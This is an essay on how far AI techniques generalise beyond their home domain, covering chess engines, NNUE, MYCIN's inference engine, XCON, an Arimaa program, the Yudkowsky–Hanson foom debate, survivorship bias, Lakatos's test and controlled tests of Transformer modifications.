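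DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues described in 2021, predicts a protein's full three-dimensional shape and required far more redesign. Its input includes similar sequences from many organisms, and attention runs both along each sequence and across the sequences at each position. The system also keeps an entry for every pair of amino acids. It updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, because those two distances limit the third. Another form of attention works on positions in space and gives the same result however the protein is rotated. At CASP14, a blind test of structure prediction in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, a little less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

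If we count techniques by the principle that explains them, attention clearly generalised to protein structure. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from attention, because AlphaFold's team changed many things at once. Several of the program's most distinctive parts encode facts about geometry and evolution that have no counterpart in translation, and a comparison with rival programs cannot separate attention's contribution from the contribution of these other parts. The protein language model is better evidence that the Transformer itself generalises because little else had to change, though its results drew less notice.

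## What it means for a technique to grow more specialised

A technique grows more specialised when successive improvements help only in its home domain and make it harder to use elsewhere. People can go on improving a technique in this way for years. Attention, by contrast, began in machine translation and spread to other domains.

Suppose the first version of a technique gains 10 points over the baseline in its home domain and 6 points in a second domain, where engineers need a month to adapt it. Five years later, the gain in the home domain, which is the one its developers track, has tripled to 30 points. The gain in the second domain is still 6 points, and adapting the technique now takes five months because engineers have to find and replace everything that people added for the home domain.

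Engineers in the second domain could go back to the first version, if somebody kept it or described it well. Specialising therefore rarely destroys generality that a technique once had. But the best version becomes less and less like the version that works in other domains, and five years of work benefit only the original domain.

### Narrow, mature and niche techniques

A technique can work in only a narrow area at one moment without growing more specialised over time. AlphaGo was narrow in 2016, but the line of work that followed it became broader.

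A technique matures as its improvement slows, but it does not necessarily become more specialised. Programmers have refined matrix multiplication routines for decades, and further gains are now small and rare, yet almost every kind of numerical program uses these routines. A young technique can specialise quickly if its developers measure it on only one task.

The market for a product is also a poor guide to how specialised the underlying technique is. A company might sell an image classifier only to dentists, although the same training procedure would work just as well on photographs of leaves. Chess engines have millions of users but only play chess.

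### Four histories

Some techniques are general from the start. A SAT solver, for example, takes any logical formula in a standard form and works out whether some choice of true and false values satisfies it. Geffner points out that such a solver must exploit whatever structure it finds in a problem to approach the performance of a program written for the problem's domain. A general method therefore often performs worse at first than specialised programs.

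Attention started as a specialised technique and then spread. Alpha-beta search, a method for choosing moves in games, became more specialised. It suits any two-player game in which both sides see everything, but programmers added refinements for chess, shogi and other games, and many refinements made for one game do not apply to the others.

Other techniques are specialised throughout. In *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, Wu (2015) describes several thousand lines of code that determine whether a player of the board game Arimaa can win within the current turn. The code was written solely for this purpose and matches patterns of pieces that occur only in Arimaa.

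Whether a technique counts as general or specialised depends on when it is judged. At the end of 2014, attention had worked in translation and hardly anywhere else, so its record looked much like that of a technique that would never spread beyond translation.

### Computer chess

Alpha-beta search saves work by skipping moves that cannot change its decision. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees it a score of at least +1. It then examines a second move and finds that the opponent's first reply brings the score down to −2. The opponent's other replies cannot raise the second move's score above −2, so the program can skip them and still reach the same decision as a program that examines everything.

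If there are b moves in every position and the program looks d moves ahead, a full search evaluates b^d final positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that alpha-beta needs only

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

of them when it always tries the best move first, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. With 35 moves and a depth of four, the number falls from 1,500,625 to 2,449.

This saving depends on guessing the good moves early, and programmers found several ways to do that. With the "killer move" heuristic, a program stores a move that worked well in one position and tries it early in similar ones. A transposition table stores earlier results so the program does not have to repeat its work when different orders of moves lead to the same position. Programmers developed these refinements largely in chess, but they require only a list of moves and a score. Specialists in one domain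 can therefore produce general improvements as well as local ones.

Other additions were much more closely tied to chess. An opening book stores prepared moves for the start of the game, and only the idea of preparing answers in advance is useful elsewhere. Endgame tables give the correct result for every position with a few pieces left, and programmers construct them by working backwards from checkmate. The tables are useless in any other game, but Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta used the same backward method to build tables for checkers. The team combined those tables with search to prove in 2007 that checkers is a draw when both sides play perfectly.

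The evaluation function, which scores a position when the search stops, held most of the chess knowledge. Programmers wrote terms for features such as doubled pawns or an exposed king, and spent years adjusting the weight of each term. Programmers working on other games could reuse the weighted sum and the habit of testing each change over many games, but not the chess features or their weights.

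IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess knowledge built into its hardware. Its dedicated chips generated moves, scored positions and carried out the last part of the search. Tech Monitor reported its speed as 200 million moves a second, against an estimated two for Kasparov. The team could adjust the weights in software, but new features generally required new circuits, and the engineers redesigned the chip between the 1996 and 1997 matches. IBM's customers used the commercial processors around the chips for many kinds of computing, but the chess circuits were useful only for chess.

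### McCarthy's complaint

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought this pursuit of strength had done the field great harm. In a draft paper, McCarthy (1989) wrote that chess programming had rarely pursued scientific aims and had become more like "a sport and … a business". He developed the point in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), written after Kasparov's defeat. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. McCarthy imagined geneticists who had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

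McCarthy named three methods that human players use and he expected programs to need for harder problems. The first was forward pruning, which means discarding unpromising moves without examining them. Chess programmers largely gave it up around 1969, because their programs sometimes discarded good moves and computers had become fast enough to examine all 40 or so possible moves. The second was reasoning by analogy. An early Soviet program rejected a move if a similar one had failed in a parallel position, unless something had changed that would make it work. The third was partitioning, which means analysing separate areas of the board and then considering how they interact. McCarthy thought a person could play almost as well on a board of 8 by 32 squares as on a normal one, while existing programs would be unable to search deeply.

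Competition gave programmers a good reason to drop all this. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) write in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that the team spent seven years preparing for a return match after Kasparov beat an earlier version in 1989. Money may have encouraged the same choice. McCarthy suspected that large companies found chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing, such as one second per move on a standard machine, so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

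AlphaGo later supported part of McCarthy's complaint, since its policy network does something close to forward pruning. But McCarthy also wrote that partitioning was "absolutely necessary for Go", and AlphaGo had no separate procedure for dividing the board, although its networks may have learned to do something similar. The killer move heuristic also uses a limited form of analogy, since it reuses good moves in similar positions. Kasparov has since argued, citing AlphaZero, that chess is still a laboratory for studying thinking.

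A method can have very little knowledge of the domain it was built for in its code and still rely on a convenient fact about that domain. The exhaustive search that McCarthy disliked contains less chess knowledge than the methods it replaced, and Richard Sutton later used computer chess as evidence for general methods. Yet the search worked partly because a chess position offers so few moves.

### A shogi network in a chess engine

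NNUE is a hard case. The programmer Yu Nasu introduced this kind of evaluation network for shogi in 2018. Its name is a reversed abbreviation of "efficiently updatable neural network". Neural networks had been too slow for alpha-beta programs, which score vast numbers of positions, and NNUE removed much of the computation.

Nasu exploited the fact that one position in a search usually differs from the next by a single move. The first layer of the network adds up a column of numbers for each piece on the board, and it has a different set of columns for each square the king can occupy. When a piece moves, the program subtracts the column for its old square and adds the one for its new square. It recalculates the whole sum only when a king moves. The later layers are small, so an ordinary processor can run the network quickly.

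Another shogi programmer, Hisayori Noda, adapted NNUE to the chess engine Stockfish. The Stockfish team adopted it in August 2020, and in their tests it raised the engine's strength by 70 to 100 Elo points. They had to supply chess inputs and train the network on chess positions, which at first they scored with Stockfish's own search and hand-written evaluation. The early chess version contained 64 unused inputs left over from shogi, where players can put captured pieces back on the board. In 2024 the team released a version without the hand-written evaluation, which programmers had refined for more than a decade.

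Chess and shogi have different rules, so by the definition used here they are separate domains, and NNUE did generalise, though only between similar games. Both games have kings, pieces that move on a grid, and strong programs that use alpha-beta search. Programmers have also used NNUE for Chinese chess, which shares all of these features. Its efficient updating would be of little use in a program that translates sentences, because one sentence does not differ from the next by a single move. NNUE is therefore best described as general across a family of games, rather than simply as general or specialised.

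### MYCIN and its shell

In the 1970s, other researchers built programs that relied mainly on specialised knowledge. Geffner traces this to the failure of earlier AI programs in situations their programmers had not foreseen. Some researchers responded by narrowing the domain until they could write down everything relevant. They built expert systems, which are programs that give advice using rules obtained from specialists.

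MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, advised doctors on blood infections using about 450 rules, each of which linked some conditions to a conclusion. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, selected which rules to use by backward chaining. It started from the conclusion it needed, looked for rules that could establish it, and prompted the doctor for any facts the rules did not supply. It also attached a number to each conclusion to show how certain that conclusion was.

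MYCIN's designers believed that its engine would work with other knowledge. In the autumn of 1974, Bill van Melle began to test this by removing its medical rules. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's book on the project, describes how he replaced them with 15 rules for diagnosing a faulty car horn, taken from a Pontiac service manual. The program worked, but the trial also revealed places where the programmers had mixed medicine into the engine, such as code that used "organism" to mean "cause". The team then built a general shell called EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN", which people could fill with their own rules.

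Bennett and Engelmore report in *Experience Using EMYCIN* how much work it took to write rules for two systems built with the EMYCIN shell. SACON advised engineers on how to set up a program that simulates stresses in structures such as aircraft wings. Its 170 rules took about two months of an expert's time to formulate and about as much work again to implement and test, or roughly four hours per rule. CLOT, which diagnosed bleeding disorders, took only about 60 hours for some 60 rules. The two figures are not directly comparable, because EMYCIN's tools had improved in the meantime and CLOT was a prototype. Its rules came from a third-year medical student, and no expert had yet refined them.

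The engine needed few changes. SACON revealed only a few places where the engine's medical origin had affected its design, mainly in the wording of questions and advice. Almost all the work of adapting it was in writing a full set of rules for each new domain.

The knowledge did not generalise, but the inference engine did, with two qualifications. First, only part of the engine proved useful outside medicine in these trials. The horn rules involved no uncertainty, and SACON did not use the certainty numbers. CLOT did use them, but it was another medical program. Second, Bennett and Engelmore measured how long the systems took to build and did not compare the systems' advice with that of a rival method. Their results are good evidence that the engine was portable, but they do not show whether it improved on the best alternative in structural engineering.

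The team also found limits in the shell. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a later chapter in the same book, acknowledges "many areas of inflexibility in MYCIN and EMYCIN", including the way the shell made designers express how a field's concepts were classified.

### XCON's growing rule base

XCON, originally called R1, was a commercial success. John McDermott wrote it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold computers with many components. The program checked each order, added missing parts and drew diagrams of how the components fitted together. McDermott (1981), in *R1*, reports that its knowledge of the task was enough to determine each step with little search. DEC's factories had used it regularly since January 1980. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page of teaching notes, reports that it had handled 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy,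 and gives an estimated saving of $25 million a year.

According to Middlesex University, XCON used forward chaining. It built up a specification from the customer's requirements, whereas MYCIN's engine worked back from possible conclusions. Different engines seem to suit diagnosis and configuration, which is another reason not to treat EMYCIN as a general engine for expert advice.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. The program performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change. That difficulty is better evidence of growing specialisation than the turnover, since configuration rules have to change when the products do. When rules depend on one another in ways that nobody has written down, they are hard to update and,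 for the same reason, hard to use elsewhere.

DEC responded by developing RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier, and began to write XCON's successor in it. A very specific problem therefore led to a tool that might be useful more widely. But Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential for maintaining XCON, which is still the domain it was developed for.

### Sorting the gains in an Arimaa program

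In his account of his Arimaa program, SHARP, Wu reports how much some of the improvements contributed. Most histories of a program leave this out. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented Arimaa in 2002 as a game that could be played with a chess set but would be difficult for computers. A player takes up to four steps in a turn, can push or pull weaker enemy pieces, and wins by getting a rabbit, the weakest piece, to the far side of the board. An average position has about 17,000 possible moves. In 2015, SHARP beat three strong human players by seven games to two in total.

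Wu started from standard chess methods, including alpha-beta search, transposition tables and killer moves. Killer moves alone made the search tens or hundreds of times faster, or more, depending on its depth. He also used tables of piece values, as chess programmers do. The values used in chess would not have helped him, but he could easily reuse the table format.

SHARP gained about 400 Elo points in the year before its victory, which made it a ten-to-one favourite against the older version. Wu measured the effect of the main changes by playing versions of the program against each other.

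| Change for 2015 | Elo gain | Portable or local |
|---|---|---|
| Generators for tactical moves | 80 | Local patterns, found by a portable procedure |
| Placing pieces near the enemy pieces they beat most efficiently | Nearly 80 | Local |
| Penalty for crowding strong pieces together | About 35 | Mostly local |
| Allowing for sudden wins by the losing side | About 15 | Portable formula, local inputs |
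| Minor changes and faster code | About 190, by subtraction | Unsorted |

The subtraction gives a rough figure, because gains measured separately may not add up. Still, the four named changes account for about half of the total, and all four contain knowledge of Arimaa.

Wu's move generators show why it is difficult to sort techniques into general and specialised ones. Wu looked for positions in which an expert's move was much better, by SHARP's own evaluation, than anything his generators produced. He then wrote code to produce that kind of move and repeated the process. The resulting code is useless in chess because it deals with traps and elephants, but the procedure could work in any game with expert records and a reasonable evaluation function.

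The generators also made late move reduction effective, a portable method that chess programmers use widely. It searches moves less deeply when they seem unlikely to be good. Wu had had at most limited success with it in Arimaa because his program could not identify the good moves fast enough during the search. Once the generators did this while producing only about 3% of the legal moves, late move reduction worked very well. Some of the 80 points therefore came from a local improvement and a general method acting together, and can't be correctly divided between them.

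A list of one year's gains also leaves out everything the program had at the start of the year. Wu got alpha-beta search and its standard refinements from earlier programmers, so the 400 points don't include these methods, although SHARP could hardly have played without them. If we measure only recent improvements to a mature system, we will tend to find local progress, because the general methods are already in the baseline.

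### The removal test

Van Melle's experiment with the car horn suggests a test for other systems. A researcher would remove everything that depends on the original domain and see what remains, then add the knowledge that a new domain requires, record how much work this takes, and compare the result with the best method in the new domain.

| System | What to remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess program | Opening book, endgame tables, evaluation features and weights | Alpha-beta search and its ways of ordering moves |
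| Deep Blue's chess chip | Circuits for moves and evaluation | Very little |
| Stockfish's first NNUE network | Chess inputs and trained weights | A network that a program can update cheaply after a small change |
| MYCIN | Medical rules | Backward chaining, certainty numbers and tools for explaining advice |
| XCON | Configuration rules | A forward-chaining engine |

The test should use a working program, because a design diagram won't show everything. MYCIN's designers thought they had kept medicine out of the engine until van Melle tried to replace the medical knowledge. The new domain should also be demanding enough to use every part of the program. The car horn was too simple and left unused much of MYCIN's machinery for gathering and weighing evidence.

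Researchers can also learn from running the stripped system in the home domain, with the baseline's ordinary parts in place of those removed. They can do this before anyone has tried a second domain. If performance collapses, most of it depended on the local knowledge. If the system performs as well as before or better, as AlphaGo Zero did without human games, the local knowledge was not needed.

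However, a technique can contain almost no knowledge specific to the domain where it was developed and still fail to transfer to another. In its plain form, Monte Carlo tree search needs only the rules of a game and a way to play random moves. It had transformed computer Go by 2009, when two researchers tried it in Arimaa. Wu reports that neither had significant success, and the programs that won the Arimaa computer championships kept using alpha-beta search.

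## What one success can tell in advance

A technique with little local knowledge may still not spread, as the failure of Monte Carlo tree search in Arimaa shows. We can also look at the technique's record, but early on this is usually a single success. In October 2017, for example, AlphaGo Zero had succeeded at Go, and nobody had published an attempt to use its method on anything else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson drew opposite lessons from it. They had argued since 2008 about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast, over weeks or even hours, that it overtakes the rest of the world. They disagreed partly about whether ability comes mainly from a few good general methods or from a lot of accumulated detail.

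### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky did not number his premises in his essay for MIRI, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If ability in a domain depends mainly on accumulated knowledge, a program that discards this knowledge should do worse.
2. AlphaGo Zero discarded what people had learned about Go over centuries, and it played better than the versions that had used human games.
3. If adapting AI to a domain takes many special components from many companies, a single laboratory should not get far ahead with a simple design.
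4. DeepMind got far ahead with a simpler design than before.
5. General design, which both men call "architecture", therefore matters more than Hanson believed, and accumulated detail matters less.

AlphaGo Zero discarded human knowledge of Go, including joseki, the standard corner sequences that players study for years. It built up its own detailed knowledge through self-play and stored it in the network's parameters. The result shows that a general method can replace detailed human knowledge when it can generate unlimited practice, but not that detailed knowledge matters little.

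Yudkowsky expected this objection. He accepted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but pointed out that people still needed centuries to learn to play it well. Someone on Hanson's side could answer that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast learner can pick up only slowly. Yudkowsky asked for that assumption to be stated in writing so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

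The claim about DeepMind's lead is weaker. Yudkowsky himself suggested that rivals might be unable to copy AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's specialised chips or DeepMind's skill in using known ideas. If the chips were the reason, the lead is weak evidence about design.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied within days that computer science already has many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks in many domains. Computers sort lists far better than people can, and linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, makes superhuman predictions with little more than matrix inversion. All these tools together have not come close to producing a system with abilities as broad as the world economy's. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more tool, and doubted that it was the last one needed, or even close to the last. Engineers solve most problems by combining simple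 tools in complicated ways, and the hardest part is usually managing the complications.

Sorting and regression generalise, by the definition used here, so Hanson was denying that a few such techniques are enough, not that techniques can spread to many domains. Someone could expect AlphaGo Zero's method to work far beyond Go and still agree with him.

Yudkowsky thought it very suggestive that a narrow success had come from components that looked general. Hanson replied that components can look more general than the task at hand without being general enough for the full range of human work. For example, AlphaGo Zero's network and tree search both have uses outside Go, but together they need a problem with definite moves and a clear result, and much human work has neither.

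A reader objected that Hanson was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence. Earlier programs had captured the structure of a game through a complicated combination of parts, and AlphaGo Zero had replaced many of those parts with one central method. Hanson answered with a comparison to terrorism. A big attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent or more deadly, but every quiet day is weak evidence of the opposite, and over a long period the two may cancel out. This comparison is fair if AlphaGo Zero was an ordinary addition to the list of tools, but it understates the evidence if AlphaGo Zero gave a bigger advantage over a wider range of tasks than earlier tools had. Hanson denied that it did, and this seems to be the main disagreement.

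Another reader, who leaned towards Hanson, proposed two findings that would favour Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform in design, and long-run data showing that AI systems had become more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that evidence of this kind would be the most relevant. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records another kind of evidence, examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system. Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean how far progress comes from a few large innovations, which he thinks are rare.

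To use the long-run data, we would need a way to measure complexity. The program that trains a neural network can stay almost the same length while the network grows a thousandfold. AI systems have therefore become far more capable with little added complexity if we count lines of code, but their complexity has grown enormously if we count what the network has learned or the data it learned from. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting later on MIRI's essay, saw the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 as a repeat of AlphaGo Zero, because a very simple design with a great deal of computing power beat many specialised programs. Hanson could reply that these models learned from a vast amount of human writing, which is accumulated detail in another form.

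### Chess as a second test

In their exchange, neither man made a prediction that anyone could soon check, but two readers of MIRI's essay did. They posted on the discussion site LessWrong as Zvi and gjm, before DeepMind had published any chess results.

Zvi expected the method to work in chess with almost no changes. He listed the properties of Go that seemed to make it suitable: a limited set of moves, no chance, no hidden information, and a definite winner. Chess is similar enough in these respects. He was less sure about poker, where a program trained against itself might have weaknesses an opponent could exploit.

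The other reader, gjm, doubted that the method would beat the best chess programs on equal hardware. Convolutional networks suit Go because its board is large compared with the patterns that matter on it, but a chess board is tiny. Counting the pieces quickly gives a fair idea of who is ahead in chess, and Go has no equally quick measure. Almost any legal chess move might be the best, so a network that narrows the choice could easily miss it. The most successful neural chess program gjm knew of, Giraffe, was much weaker than conventional ones.

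AlphaZero's results appeared less than two months later, and Zvi was right about chess. But gjm still had a doubt about the hardware. By a rough calculation that treats different kinds of computer operation as equal, AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish, or roughly 12 doublings. If each doubling adds 20 Elo points, the same power would have made Stockfish about 240 points stronger, enough to score about 80% against itself on the original hardware. That was slightly better than AlphaZero did. The match was therefore just about consistent with the view that chess engines play best without a neural network. Stockfish's later gains from NNUE on ordinary processors are good evidence against that view.

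Chess was a useful test because informed people disagreed about the result beforehand. It also tested whether the method would work in a second domain, which is the question that matters for techniques, without testing the much larger question of foom.

### Grading the predictions

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay from 2023, grades the predictions the two men made between 2008 and 2013. The grader asked whose view would have misled a believer more, because someone who held the better view should have been less surprised by what followed.

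| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Closer to events, according to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson |
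| Do improvements in one AI project help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can the right design do without most human knowledge? | Yes | No | Hard to call |
| Do simple designs generalise widely? | Unclear whether he predicted it | Unclear | Hard to call |

The grader put Hanson slightly ahead overall, though a reader who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it even. On the question about human knowledge, the grader counted AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky, and general language models as evidence for Hanson because they learn from much of what people have written. Which matters more depends on whether future general systems look more like language models or AlphaGo Zero, and the grader was unsure.

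The question of whether improvements spread between AI projects is the closest to ours. Yudkowsky believed in powerful general methods but expected an improvement to stay inside the project that made it, because AI designs in 2008 were too different from one another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as car designs had, and improvements then to spread. Most of the field did converge on neural networks and later on the Transformer, so a better Transformer now helps with speech, text and images. Hanson's scepticism about big insights led him to predict correctly that techniques would generalise.

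Several commenters rejected this grade. One argued that Yudkowsky was referring to what a system learns about solving problems, which a neural network stores in its trained parameters. A change to one network's parameters is nearly useless to another network, and developers usually train new models from scratch. Others replied that engineers can average the parameters of networks that share their early training, or join a vision model to a language model with a little extra training. Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate techniques, which have spread easily, from learned parameters, which have moved between models only under certain conditions.

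Commenters also disagreed on the question about simple designs. Yudkowsky has since claimed that GPT-3 fitted his side of the debate better than Hanson's, because a simple design worked across many domains. The grader searched some 700 pages of the debate for the argument Yudkowsky said he had made and did not find it. One commenter still thought Yudkowsky was obviously ahead on very general designs, and Hanson just as obviously ahead on the importance of computing power and large investments. Another thought Hanson's admiration for Cyc showed that he really expected separate skills to need a lot of separate engineering. This reading is plausible, but it shows how freely a grader can interpret the debate when neither man wrote down what would count against him.

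### The first-step fallacy

AI researchers have long tended to infer from an early success that a general one will follow. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) discusses the "first-step fallacy", a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum towards full intelligence from the start, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

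Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, had already made the comparison with a human climber. He found a common pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation, where quick success on simple tasks led to high hopes and then to unexpected difficulty. For example, a mechanical dictionary for translation existed by 1954. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over the next ten years, but programs still could not choose the right word from its context. In 1960, the creator of a program that proved theorems in school geometry predicted, wrongly, that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

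Dreyfus also warned about moving techniques between domains. Researchers assumed that rules of thumb from theorem proving must be relevant to understanding language, because they placed both on one scale of intelligence. He thought the two kinds of task differed in nature.

Dreyfus's own forecasts suggest the best reply to his argument that one success cannot show that more will follow, which is that a run of failures cannot show that progress has ended. He put chess and Go among the tasks that digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and everyday language among those they could not handle at all, and he concluded that they were near their limit. Computers now play both games better than any person, and language models translate and hold conversations. Paul Armer, whom Dreyfus quotes, had made the similar point that even if machines face some upper limit, nothing showed that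 the machines of the day were close to it. Dreyfus's defenders can fairly answer that AlphaGo learned its patterns from examples rather than using the kind of hand-written rules he criticised. Deep Blue, however, won at chess largely through search and a hand-written evaluation.

An early success can be evidence that a technique will generalise, though it is a fallacy to treat it as proof. Climbing a tree is no evidence that we can reach the moon, because people could climb trees whether or not the moon was within reach. A success is informative if it would have been unlikely for a technique that would not generalise. To judge AlphaGo Zero's success at Go as evidence, we would need to know how often techniques succeed in their first domain and then fail in all others.

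### The techniques people remember

The history of AI is a poor place to find that number because of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. People describe attention as a general technique because it spread, and textbooks explain it for the same reason. Textbooks leave out most of the methods that won a translation contest in the same years and then disappeared.

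Suppose 100 techniques succeed in their home domains and 15 of them later generalise. A textbook covers 12 of those 15 but only 6 of the other 85. A student who reads it will see that two-thirds of the techniques it covers generalised, when the true proportion among all 100 is 15%.

The same bias affects attempts to find the signs of a general technique. If most of the famous techniques are simple, but most of the forgotten ones were too, then simplicity does not help predict which techniques will generalise. Unpublished failures make this bias worse. Zvi complained in 2017 that laboratories do not report negative results, so DeepMind might have tried its method on many problems without success and nobody outside would know.

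A fairer study would start with a list of every technique that beat its baseline at a major conference in 2014, including the obscure ones. Attention would be one of hundreds on that list. The researcher would then count how many had worked in other domains ten years later.

### Lakatos's test

Around 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging a line of research by the direction it is moving in. He studied "research programmes", series of theories that share a core of ideas while scientists change the assumptions around it. He called a programme progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the changes only account for results that scientists already have. One of his examples of progress was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared in 1758.

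Developers can predict where a technique will work, even though the technique itself is not a theory. The principle behind the technique then serves as the core, and the encodings and settings are the surrounding assumptions. A line of work is progressive if its changes bring success in new domains that someone named beforehand, and degenerating if each change only repairs a weakness in the original domain.

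By this standard, the AlphaGo line looked progressive early on. The AlphaGo Zero team had named the changes the method would need for another game, and versions for chess and shogi soon followed. XCON looks degenerating because its rules kept changing to match one company's products, although it may have been worth the money to that company.

Hanson used a similar standard in the foom debate. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he thought people can't reliably tell an idea that explains past events from one fitted to them afterwards, so he preferred ideas from economics that had already made successful predictions. The grader thought this policy had done well in the debate.

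Lakatos's test is less useful for deciding when to give up on a programme. He accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and Paul Feyerabend objected that the test therefore never requires a scientist to abandon anything. For example, Mitchell recounts that the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked on fairly simple examples but did not scale up to complex problems. Someone applying the test in 1995 might well have called them a degenerating programme. Around 2010, huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods allowed them to scale.

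### How much a second domain adds

A calculation with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows why a second domain matters so much. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that 10% of new techniques will generalise. A technique that will generalise has a probability of 0.8 of succeeding at home. One that will not still has a probability of 0.5, because its developers tune it there. After a success at home, the probability that the technique will generalise is

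(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.53 ≈ 15%.

Now somebody tries the technique in a second domain, chosen independently of its developers. It succeeds there with probability 0.6 if it is one that will generalise and 0.05 if it is not. If it does succeed, the probability becomes

(0.08 × 0.6) / (0.08 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.05) = 0.048 / 0.0705 ≈ 68%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 imaginary techniques.

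| | Will generalise | Will not | Share that will generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new techniques | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Succeed at home | 800 | 4,500 | 15% |
| Also succeed in the second domain | 480 | 225 | 68% |

Success in the original domain is weak evidence that a technique will generalise, because techniques that only grow more specialised often succeed there too. That success is only 1.6 times as likely for a technique that will generalise, while success in the second domain is 12 times as likely. A failure in the second domain would lower the probability that the technique will generalise from 15% to about 7%, so it would not be decisive.

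Yudkowsky argues, in effect, that AlphaGo Zero's success in Go was unusual. If only one in ten of the techniques that don't generalise could win in their original domain without any human knowledge of it, we should replace 0.5 with 0.1, and that success alone would raise the probability that the technique generalises to 47%. Hanson's list of simple tools is a reason to doubt that such successes are so rare, or that the techniques behind them generalise as far as Yudkowsky thought.

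The second domain also has to be a fair choice. If it closely resembles the home domain, a technique that does not generalise widely is more likely to succeed there, as NNUE did in moving from shogi to chess. If such a technique has a 0.4 probability of succeeding in the second domain, instead of 0.05, a success there raises our estimate that the technique generalises from 15% to only about 21%. Selective reporting has a similar effect. A team that tries ten unrelated domains and reports any success will have one to report about 40% of the time even when its technique does not generalise. Its report should therefore raise our estimate from 15% to about 31%, rather than to 68%.

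## Controlled tests of whether improvements carry over

Selective reporting would matter less if someone tested many published improvements under the same conditions and reported every result. Two teams have done this for changes to the Transformer, and both found that most of the changes did not help. A third team has checked whether networks that do better on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, also do better on medical scans, satellite pictures and other images used in practice.

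### Forty changes in one codebase

By 2020, researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but the best-known language models used few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues, most of them at Google, tried to find out why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They rebuilt more than 40 of the changes in one codebase, Mesh TensorFlow, and compared each with the same baseline, a 223-million-parameter Transformer that differed only slightly from the 2017 original. With a few exceptions, they matched each variant to the baseline in parameter count or computation and kept the training settings fixed.

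In pre-training, each model learned to fill in missing stretches of web text. The team then trained it further on three tasks: the SuperGLUE language-understanding tests, summarising articles, and answering factual questions from memory. They also trained each design from scratch to translate English into German. They ran the first eighth of pre-training five times for each design to see how much the results varied by chance.

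Most of the changes gave no meaningful gain. Some that helped were minor, such as a different way of normalising the numbers inside the network. Others made the model larger or slower. The Switch Transformer, for example, had about five times as many parameters as the baseline, though it used only some of them at each step. Several of the successful changes, including the Switch Transformer, were first developed in Mesh TensorFlow.

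Changes that succeed in the home codebase could depend on quirks of that code, a kind of specialisation that no description of the technique would reveal, but they don't have to. Developers now use one of these changes, the mixture of experts, in many large language models. It sends each piece of text through only a few of many sub-networks.

The most useful winners were gated activations. They change the small network that follows attention in each Transformer layer. The original version multiplies each position's vector x by a matrix W, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. A gated version computes

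f(Wx) × Vx,

entry by entry, before the last multiplication. V is another learned matrix and f is a smooth function, so one set of numbers controls how much of the other gets through. In the short runs, a gated version called SwiGLU reduced the prediction error on unseen text from 2.182 to 2.127. Repeated runs of the same design varied by only about 0.005, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. SwiGLU also beat the baseline on all three language jobs and in translation, at the same speed.

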